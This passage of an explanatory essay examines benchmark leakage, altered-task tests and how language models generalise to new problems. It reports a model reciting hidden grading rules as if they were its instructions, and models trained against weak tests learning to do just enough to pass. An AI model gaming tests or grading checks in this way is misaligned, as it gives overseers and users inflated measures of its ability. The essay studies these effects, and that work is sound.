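| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA items leaked (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 items leaked (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on all 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

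With leaked items marked wrong, ERNIE drops from first place to last.

Even a strict rule can produce false matches. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. For this reason, the rule flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for each of the four models. Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of leakage, but they still marked the items wrong in the corrected averages. These items account for about half a point of each model's loss, roughly a third of the total for DeepSeek's model.

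The rule also misses many possible leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but its reference programs can differ. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it also wrote out the matching reference program for only 6.1%. If reciting the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's corrected average falls further, to 60.93. A model that recites nothing may still have trained on the test, so the zeros in the table don't prove the data was clean.

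### Marking leaked items wrong or leaving them out

The corrected averages don't estimate what the models would have scored without exposure. ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems and solved all of the other six, so its corrected score of 3.66% is the highest it could have received under this rule.

ERNIE's results are very different when the leaked items are left out instead of marked wrong. The last column here is derived from the published figures.

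| Benchmark | Reported score | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% |
| Average of all 20 | 85.2% | 68.6% | about 84% |

By this method ERNIE loses only about a point on average and keeps its lead. This probably underestimates the effect of exposure, because ERNIE may have trained on many of the items it didn't recite. Qin and colleagues' method overestimates it, because ERNIE could have solved many of the leaked items anyway. On OpenBookQA, for example, the other three models scored between 88% and 96% without reciting any items under the strict rule, so having seen the answers could have added little to ERNIE's score.

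GPQA is more informative because its questions are hard enough for exposure to matter. ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the rest. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the whole test. If the leaked questions were no easier than the others, exposure raised ERNIE's score by about 9 points and accounted for its entire lead on this benchmark.

When ERNIE scores 100% on HumanEval, most of that figure is training accuracy reported as test accuracy. This makes the score an unreliable measure of how well the model handles new problems, but the model need not be any worse at them than if it had never seen the test, so this isn't overfitting in the narrow sense. On the GPQA questions that it didn't recite, ERNIE did about as well as competing models.

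Readers can work this out only because Qin and colleagues published leakage rates alongside both sets of scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with such an audit trail, including leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks.

### Altered tasks and remembered grading rules

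Leakage checks can't detect when a developer trains on imitations of a benchmark. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced in October 2026, tests for this by altering tasks that agents may have learned too specifically. It changes either the requirements or the starting code in 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs. Some changes are small, such as requiring filenames in lowercase. Lo and Lo updated the reference solutions and tests to match, and found that the changes sharply reduced many agents' scores.

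Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers take these drops as a sign that leading models may have overfitted to specific benchmarks.

That may be right, but an extra requirement also gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. Both agents' success rates fell by a little under a fifth. An agent that had never seen DeepSWE would show about the same drop if it overlooked the new requirement on 18% of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. Testing an older model could help settle this. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70%. If GPT-5.5 had no chance to train on DeepSWE and its success rate fell just as far on MaxxBench, the altered tasks would simply be harder. With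 only 89 tasks, the 2.5-point difference between the two agents' drops is too small to show that one developer targeted the benchmark more than the other.

Evidence that Kimi K3.1 had learned parts of a benchmark comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses hidden tests to grade an agent's work at the command line. The benchmark matters commercially, and 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model's launch, gave K3.1 Pro's score as 65.7%, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. An outside firm ran the benchmark and got 67%. Rerunning the benchmark can expose a misreported score but not contamination, because the tasks are the same.

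Schaeffer and Räuker reported in November 2026 that K3.1 presented grading rules found only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, K3, never did. When Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment, an automatic judge found suspected cases of this on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. They also wrote the start of each model's reasoning and asked the model to list its instructions, which produced suspected cases on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

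Some of these may be good guesses. In one task, K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, and it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests enforced. Music textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices, so a model might list matching ones without having seen the tests. The number of cases found for K3 gives a rough idea of how often guessing works, and K3.1 Pro had several times as many.

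Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task file so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 kept applying the hidden rule. Guessing doesn't explain this result. What the model had learned about the test made it do worse on a new task. Of the evidence from 2026, this comes closest to textbook overfitting, although it concerns one model and one benchmark.

### Differences between developers

The effect of exposure seems to depend heavily on who trained the model. Detected leaks account for at most a point or two of the average scores of DeepSeek's and Tencent's base models, but they may account for anywhere from 1 to 17 points of Baidu's. The same comparison is harder to make for finished coding agents, because new coding benchmarks are usually meant to be more difficult than old ones.

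Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat took this as a sign that some mid-range models do too well on easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks. But the gap could also arise without exposure to the test, because a weak model can solve some of SWE-Bench Pro's shorter tasks and still fail all of DeepSWE's longer ones.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on the old and new versions of one benchmark. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, made the new tasks larger and the grading stricter. The new reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than the old ones.

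| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

If the smallest drop, 9.1 points, reflects only the harder tasks, the excess drop is 1.4 points for GPT-6 Astra and 17 points for SWE-2. Training aimed at the benchmark could produce this pattern by raising some models' scores on the old version without making them better programmers. But the new version also rewards thoroughness and the ability to handle larger changes, and some models may be worse at those. Without a comparison model that had no exposure to the old tasks, the scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

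Either way, the old scores did not predict the new ones well. SWE-2 fell from third of the six models to last, whereas the image networks had kept almost the same order on rebuilt tests in 2019.

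## How large models perform on problems absent from their training

Image networks keep roughly the same ranking on rebuilt tests, which fits a wider pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that a model's accuracy in familiar conditions often predicts its accuracy in unfamiliar ones very closely. But even a predictable drop in accuracy can be large, and the prediction sometimes fails.

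### The line and where it breaks

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a different distribution on the vertical axis. They scaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2. On these axes, the points usually lay near a straight line. An R² of 1 would mean that they all lay exactly on it.

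| Training data | New conditions | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
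| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that 50 near-identical networks performed very differently on distorted images. A line can closely fit models that range from poor to excellent without helping anyone choose between models that perform almost equally well.

To explain the line, Miller and colleagues analysed an artificial problem with two classes of normally distributed inputs. Suppose the new conditions multiply the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ. For a linear classifier with many input variables,

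Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in familiar conditions).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the values in one of their simulations, the formula gives these results.

| Familiar accuracy | New accuracy | Shift gap | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 points | 1.4 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 points | 1.8 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 points | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 points | 15 |

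So as models improve, the shift gap can shrink in percentage points even as the change of conditions multiplies their errors by a larger factor. Someone who is used to one mistake in a thousand will get about one in 65 in the new conditions.

The linear trend broke down badly for a collection of breast tissue images. Among models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals they had trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The trend also broke down when the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures (R² = 0.44), but it largely recovered when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures (R² = 0.93). Their theory predicts this difference, because it assumes that new conditions rescale the variation in the data without changing its pattern.

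Broadly trained models may follow a different line. Some of the networks were trained only on ImageNet, not on CIFAR-10. They were less accurate on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test than on the original, but the gap was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that part of the usual drop came from adapting to one particular collection of pictures. A language model trained on much of the internet is less likely to be adapted to one collection, so a line fitted to narrowly trained image classifiers is a weak guide to its performance.

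### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading language models on 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. The models had to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which hobbyists design to be strange. Brainfuck has eight commands that work on a tape of memory cells. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and a Shakespeare program is written as a play. The code-sharing site GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

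The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the five esoteric languages, the best score was 11.2%, even though the models were given the documentation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got that score in Befunge-98, whose programs run in any direction across a grid, after seeing the results of its attempts and revising them up to five times. No model solved any problem outside the 20 easiest in any of the esoteric languages, and three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. In the three rarest languages, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts were not valid programs.

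This looks like a shift gap of 89 points on identical problems. Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave coding agents the same problems in four of the languages (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). The agents could keep files, run programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers to each problem.

| Language | GPT-5.4, best result in the first study | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, best result in the first study | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
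|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it themselves. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed the hidden tests, then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck and passed them all. When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, or 36%. Very roughly, 30 percentage points of its improvement came from being able to work and test freely, and another 60 came from generating the code with Python.

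An agent has to understand how Brainfuck behaves before it can write a working generator, even though it doesn't write the Brainfuck directly. A programmer who had to produce a lot of Brainfuck would also write a generator. The first study measured how well models write strange code with little practice, and its result doesn't extend to what they can do with ordinary tools.

The tools helped weaker models much less. On SWE-bench Verified, a familiar test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%, just behind GPT-5.4's 78.2%, but in the esoteric languages the two were 88 points apart. Advice to use generators barely helped weaker agents. Ready-made helper code raised the number of Brainfuck problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 went from 4 to 7. Sonnet had evidently been held back more by a lack of working code than by not knowing the approach.

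Newer models do well even when nobody explains the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose players must work out what to do. The surrounding software matters here too. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that the model's score on such a benchmark became nearly perfect with a custom adapter.

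### Reasoning with two operations

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this carries over to new problems. They trained small models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row.

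On combinations from training, the models got every step and answer right. When training covered every combination except moving the first letter to the end twice, they got that one right 0.01% of the time, although the intermediate step was always correct. They never succeeded when the test included an operation missing from training. Models that had seen the two operations in only one order got every answer right in the reverse order, but only because these operations give the same result in either order. Their intermediate steps were wrong.

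These models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Two larger ones, with 8 and 14 billion, showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. All are small by current standards, but the more important limitation is that their training on the task contained only two operations, which is a sample of two in the terms used earlier for Sutskever's complaint. The failure was also easy to repair, since a model quickly learned the new combination when its training data included about one example of it for every 6,700 others.

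Zhao and colleagues also propose that the error under new conditions is at most the sum of the training error, a term for the distance between the training and new distributions, and a Hoeffding margin. Zhang's networks trained on random labels are a counterexample to this bound as stated, but Zhao's experiments don't depend on it.

### Long strings

Far larger models often fail to copy long strings of two symbols, a task that looks much easier. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings such as a long run of 0s and 1s. The strings were about 128 to 4,000 tokens long, well within the length the models can read. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%, and it also fell as they became more repetitive.

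A model can copy a string in two ways. It can look up each symbol by its position, taking the 500th symbol from the 500th place in the original. Or it can find where the last few symbols it wrote occur in the original and write whatever comes next. The second method works for ordinary prose, where a run of several words rarely occurs twice. It can fail on a string of 0s and 1s, where the sequence 0110 may occur hundreds of times, sometimes followed by 0 and sometimes by 1. Wen and colleagues examined small trained networks and found that the networks used a mixture of both methods.

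The researchers blame the way current networks represent position, which makes it easy to look back a fixed distance, whereas in copying the distance depends on the length of the string. Networks with two or more layers can represent the correct method, but training tends not to find it, and an 8-billion-parameter model still failed after fine-tuning on copying. The researchers then gave each token a row and a column number, so that a symbol and its copy share a column. One-layer networks trained this way on strings of up to 100 symbols copied strings a thousand times as long without a mistake.

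"Overfitting" describes this failure badly, because the models hadn't fitted noise. The fine-tuned model had the wrong inductive bias for the task, and correcting it took a different design rather than more examples of the same kind. In practice, an agent can avoid the problem by copying a file with a command, just as the coding agents avoided writing Brainfuck.

### Problems that nobody had solved

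The answer to an open problem in mathematics can't be in a model's training data, because nobody has found it. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to the two problems that Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution is an algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best way to meet a set of linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes grows moderately with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves a conjecture that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

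Four days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found by working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers all lie on a single line. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, so Claude can't have found the proof in its training data. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages.

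Less famous problems need more care, because a solution can exist without the experts knowing about it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. In a January 2026 study, Feng and colleagues tried Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open. It addressed 13, and for 8 of those it found a solution that was already published.

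Famous proofs show that a system can solve a new problem, but they don't provide an error rate, since failures seldom make the news. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives a rare full count of successes and failures for an older system called AlphaEvolve. Out of 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8.

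In mathematics, a system can also discard its failed attempts before anyone sees them. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. With a reliable checker and 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. An assistant with the same ability that gives a single unchecked answer would be right 0.1% of the time. A model can therefore produce extraordinary results in mathematics and still be quite unreliable in work that nobody can check automatically.

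### Fifty unpublished calculations

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, with answers that were hard to guess and, as far as they knew, not publicly available. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. In one problem, the model had to find a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically. The same work took one of the physicists who published the original calculation about a day.

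Without internet access, GPT-6 Astra still got 92%, although many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of that literature. A model can therefore memorise a great deal and still use it correctly on a new problem, unlike Extraordinary Ellie with her old exam papers. Some contributors had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so the researchers can't rule out that a few answers leaked.

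The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 54% on the unpublished problems with internet access, 44 points below GPT-6 Astra. On *Physics* (2025), a public benchmark of university problems, it scored 88.2%, against Astra's 90.4%. Something similar happened to Kimi K2.5 in the esoteric languages. The unpublished problems are also harder, so novelty may not explain the whole difference.

Chandra and colleagues call their 50 problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a known technique extends a known result. They discuss why AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Before reaching a problem like these, a physicist has to construct a theory, decide what to ask of it, and turn the question into a calculation. Those earlier steps have no answer key, which also makes them hard to train on.

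### Events after training

Forecasting tests a model on questions whose answers don't exist yet. It also allows a comparison with humans, which fresh benchmarks often lack, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest no AI had won before, according to Agence France-Presse's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

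Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by 20 points. If the bots were only repeating what they had learned in training, they should have fallen behind people who follow events.

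The result is weaker evidence of how forecasting systems would perform during radical change. The systems can look up recent news, and many questions are about whether a familiar kind of event will happen by a certain date, for which past frequencies are a good guide. A summer in which the world changed abruptly would be a harder test for both the systems and the professionals.

### More code than software

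None of this settles Sutskever's puzzle of why models score highly but are only modestly useful, so it helps to look at people's output at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Developers proposed twice as many code changes each, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. If the AI's code had often failed in unfamiliar parts of the firm's software, we would expect the firm to have reversed a larger share. However, developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, and the firm would reverse a faulty change only if somebody noticed the fault.

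Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A shortfall like this can arise even if the AI makes no mistakes. Let s be the share of the work behind a release that consists of coding, and let AI make the coding k times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the rate of releases rises by a factor of

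1 / (1 − s + s/k).

With k = 2.8 (a 180% increase), releases rise by 30% if s is about 0.36. Planning, review, testing and approval would make up the other 64%, which is plausible for many teams. Even if AI had made coding infinitely fast, releases would have risen by only 56%. The same figures would also fit if much of the extra code were useless, so they aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

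For routine changes, the evidence on reversals favours the first explanation. If so, the gap between code and releases depends mostly on how people organise work, and the gap between releases and downloads depends on what users want and have time to try. A model that generalised better would do little to narrow either gap, except where it made review unnecessary.

Larger jobs do expose weaknesses in the models themselves. Snorkel AI publishes results for a benchmark in which agents extend 36 programs through 196 stages. GPT-6 Astra passed about 69% of the stages when only the core requirements counted and 16% under strict scoring. The maintainers in METR's study were reacting to similar shortcomings. The code is poor in these cases, but the model hasn't necessarily failed to generalise, because training against weak tests may have taught it to do just enough to pass them.

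Comparisons between the newest models don't separate these causes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the previous leader on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. To find out how much of a model's work reaches users, researchers would have to follow that work through a company, as He and colleagues did.

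### What counts as new

When a model has been trained on most of what people have published, it is hard to say what was absent from its training. The physics problems had new answers but known methods. In the months before the Riemann proof, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research. One could describe this result, like most mathematics, as a new combination of old ideas.

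New combinations are still a serious test because there are too many to memorise. If mathematics had 1,000 standard techniques and a proof used five in order, there would be 10^15 possible sequences, about 67 for every token in a training set of 15 trillion. Zhao's small models failed on a single new combination of two operations, but the models that solve open problems have to find combinations nobody has written down. So whatever limited the small models doesn't limit all language models in the same way.

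A new kind of task is harder to define. Writing Brainfuck code is a new kind of task if we classify tasks by programming language, but a familiar one if we classify it as "read the manual, try things and fix what breaks". A critic can choose the broader description after a success and say that training covered the task, while a defender can choose the narrower one after a failure. Anyone who claims that models can't handle new kinds of task should therefore name the tasks before anyone tests a model on them.

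With artificial tasks, researchers can measure how much of the range of tasks training must cover for a model to handle the rest. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to infer a linear rule from up to 50 examples. Each rule was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a set angle of a fixed one. When that angle was less than about 120°, the networks did well on directions within the training range and worse on those outside it. When it was larger, they did about equally well on all directions, even those almost opposite the centre of the training range.

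In ten dimensions, though, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of any given direction. When Goddard and colleagues added noise to the examples, the change came at about 135°, a range that covers more than 99% of directions. So the networks learned a general method from a nearly complete set of tasks. Even networks trained only within 45°, on less than 1% of directions, showed some ability to generalize, doing better outside that range than they could have by choosing the nearest familiar direction.

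An ideal statistician who believed that every task came from the training range could do no better than choose the nearest familiar direction. Within that range, specialised networks outperformed ordinary least squares when given few examples, because training had biased them toward the right kind of rule. Outside it, the networks beat the ideal statistician only because they hadn't fitted the training distribution perfectly. A closer fit would have made them worse at tasks outside the range, even with noiseless data and unlimited examples of familiar tasks.

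## Whether the cures for overfitting prevent failure in new situations

The standard cures for overfitting are to collect more data, make the data more varied, restrain the model with regularisation, stop training early, and check the result on held-out examples. If AI systems fail in new situations because they have overfitted, these cures should make the failures rarer. The first four can shrink the generalisation gap, which the last can measure, but they shrink the shift gap much less reliably, and mostly when the training data vary in the same respect as the new situation.

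### More levels of the same game

The cleanest measurements come from video games with automatically generated levels, because researchers can make as many training levels as they like. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced the game CoinRun for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They gave every agent the same amount of practice but varied the number of levels it practised on, then tested it on new levels from the same generator.

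| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The number of levels needed depends on the game and the network. A smaller network still had a gap of 1.7 points after 16,000 CoinRun levels, and in a maze game the gap did not close until about 128,000 levels.

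Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to 16 games, together called Procgen, and found that agents needed to practise on as many as 10,000 levels to do well on new ones. Agents that practised on levels in a fixed order became competent at the first several and seemed to be making progress, but tests on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. Larger networks did better on new levels, contrary to the classical advice to prefer a simpler model.

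These agents are tiny by current standards, but the results fit the textbook account, in which the generalisation gap disappears with enough examples from one source. The agent with unlimited levels encountered about 2 million, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so more levels could not prevent the failure when the coin was moved. According to CeSIA, placing the coin at random during training did prevent it.

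### Pooling data from several sources

Varied training data is therefore a more promising cure than more data, but a model can still overfit to the kind of variety it was trained on. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that training on generated game levels stopped agents from overfitting to particular levels but could leave them overfitted to the kind of level the generator produced.

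One way to add variety is to combine datasets that different people collected. Shen and colleagues tried this with their detectors of AI-written text, training on three benchmarks and testing on a fourth. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark used for testing | Detector trained on that benchmark | Best detector trained on the other three | Best single detector from elsewhere |
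|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.828 | 0.920 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.725 |

Pooling helped a little on two benchmarks. On the other two, MAGE and IntelLabs, it did worse than a single detector from elsewhere, which for MAGE was one that OpenAI released in 2019. MAGE covers ten topic areas and 27 text generators, more than any of the others, so three narrower collections may not have covered enough to train a detector for it. IntelLabs consists only of peer reviews, and the pooled detector had almost no room to improve there.

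### Copying answers and learning by trial

Some researchers think the training method matters more than the data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce worked answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first method leads to memorisation and the second to generalisation.

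One study trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks, then tested it with different rules stated in the prompt. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training and "left" in the test.

| Task under the new rules | Before further training | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
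|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simpler explanation than catastrophic overfitting for failures like the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. They reproduced this kind of failure in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, by fine-tuning a model to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the prompt asked for numbers or letters instead, the model solved no puzzles.

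The researchers then built a fake version in which the prompt asked for numbers but the game still accepted only the old words. The model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still play Sokoban, but it had learned to ignore the instructions because they were identical in every training example. Held-out puzzles with the usual instructions could not have revealed this shortcut.

Lin and colleagues next replaced the four words with random ones in each training example. They also tried adding written reasoning to the answers.

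| Training of the Qwen model | Usual puzzles | Three new sets of action names | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied action names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| Answers with reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| Reasoning and varied action names | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Varying the names almost eliminated the failure on new names but did nothing for harder puzzles. Each remedy worked best on the kind of change it addressed, and neither made the model robust in general. The results cover only two tasks and two small models. On one of the harder card games, reinforcement learning still performed better.

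Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may also come from seeing more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that fine-tuning usually shows a model one correct solution to each question, while reinforcement learning in their set-up used eight attempts. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

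Fine-tuning on one solution per question did worse than reinforcement learning. It did nearly as well when given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000. It matched reinforcement learning once the researchers added some 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of those contained good intermediate steps. Larger collections also contained more of the rare methods of solving a problem, and the model used these more often on the new tasks. The best mixture beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so it still depended on earlier trial and error.

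The dispute continues, as *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) still finds that fine-tuning tends to make a model lose some of its general abilities. It attributes this to fine-tuning quickly adding specialised internal features, whereas reinforcement learning mostly leaves the original features in place. The conflicting findings can both hold if fine-tuning narrows a model only when the set of answers it trains on is narrow, rather than large and varied.

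The gains from reinforcement learning also shrink in new environments. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small language models as agents in one of five environments, including a web shop, a simulated household and a grid world. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised one agent's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Agents gained 15 to 79 points in the environment they had trained in, but an average of about 3.4 points in the others.

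Two of the ten agents did worse on average outside the environment they trained in, one of them only slightly. The other had trained in the grid world, which lists the available actions at every step, and it came to depend on that list. Its score in the web shop, which has no such list, fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Training on all five environments together gave good results in all five, but this doesn't test how an agent would do in a new environment.

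### Regularisation and early stopping

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and found that the usual regularisers narrowed the generalisation gap. These included penalising large parameters, randomly switching off parts of the network, and painting coloured rectangles over parts of the picture. Making some of the agent's actions random helped even more. None of these methods gives an agent any evidence about whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

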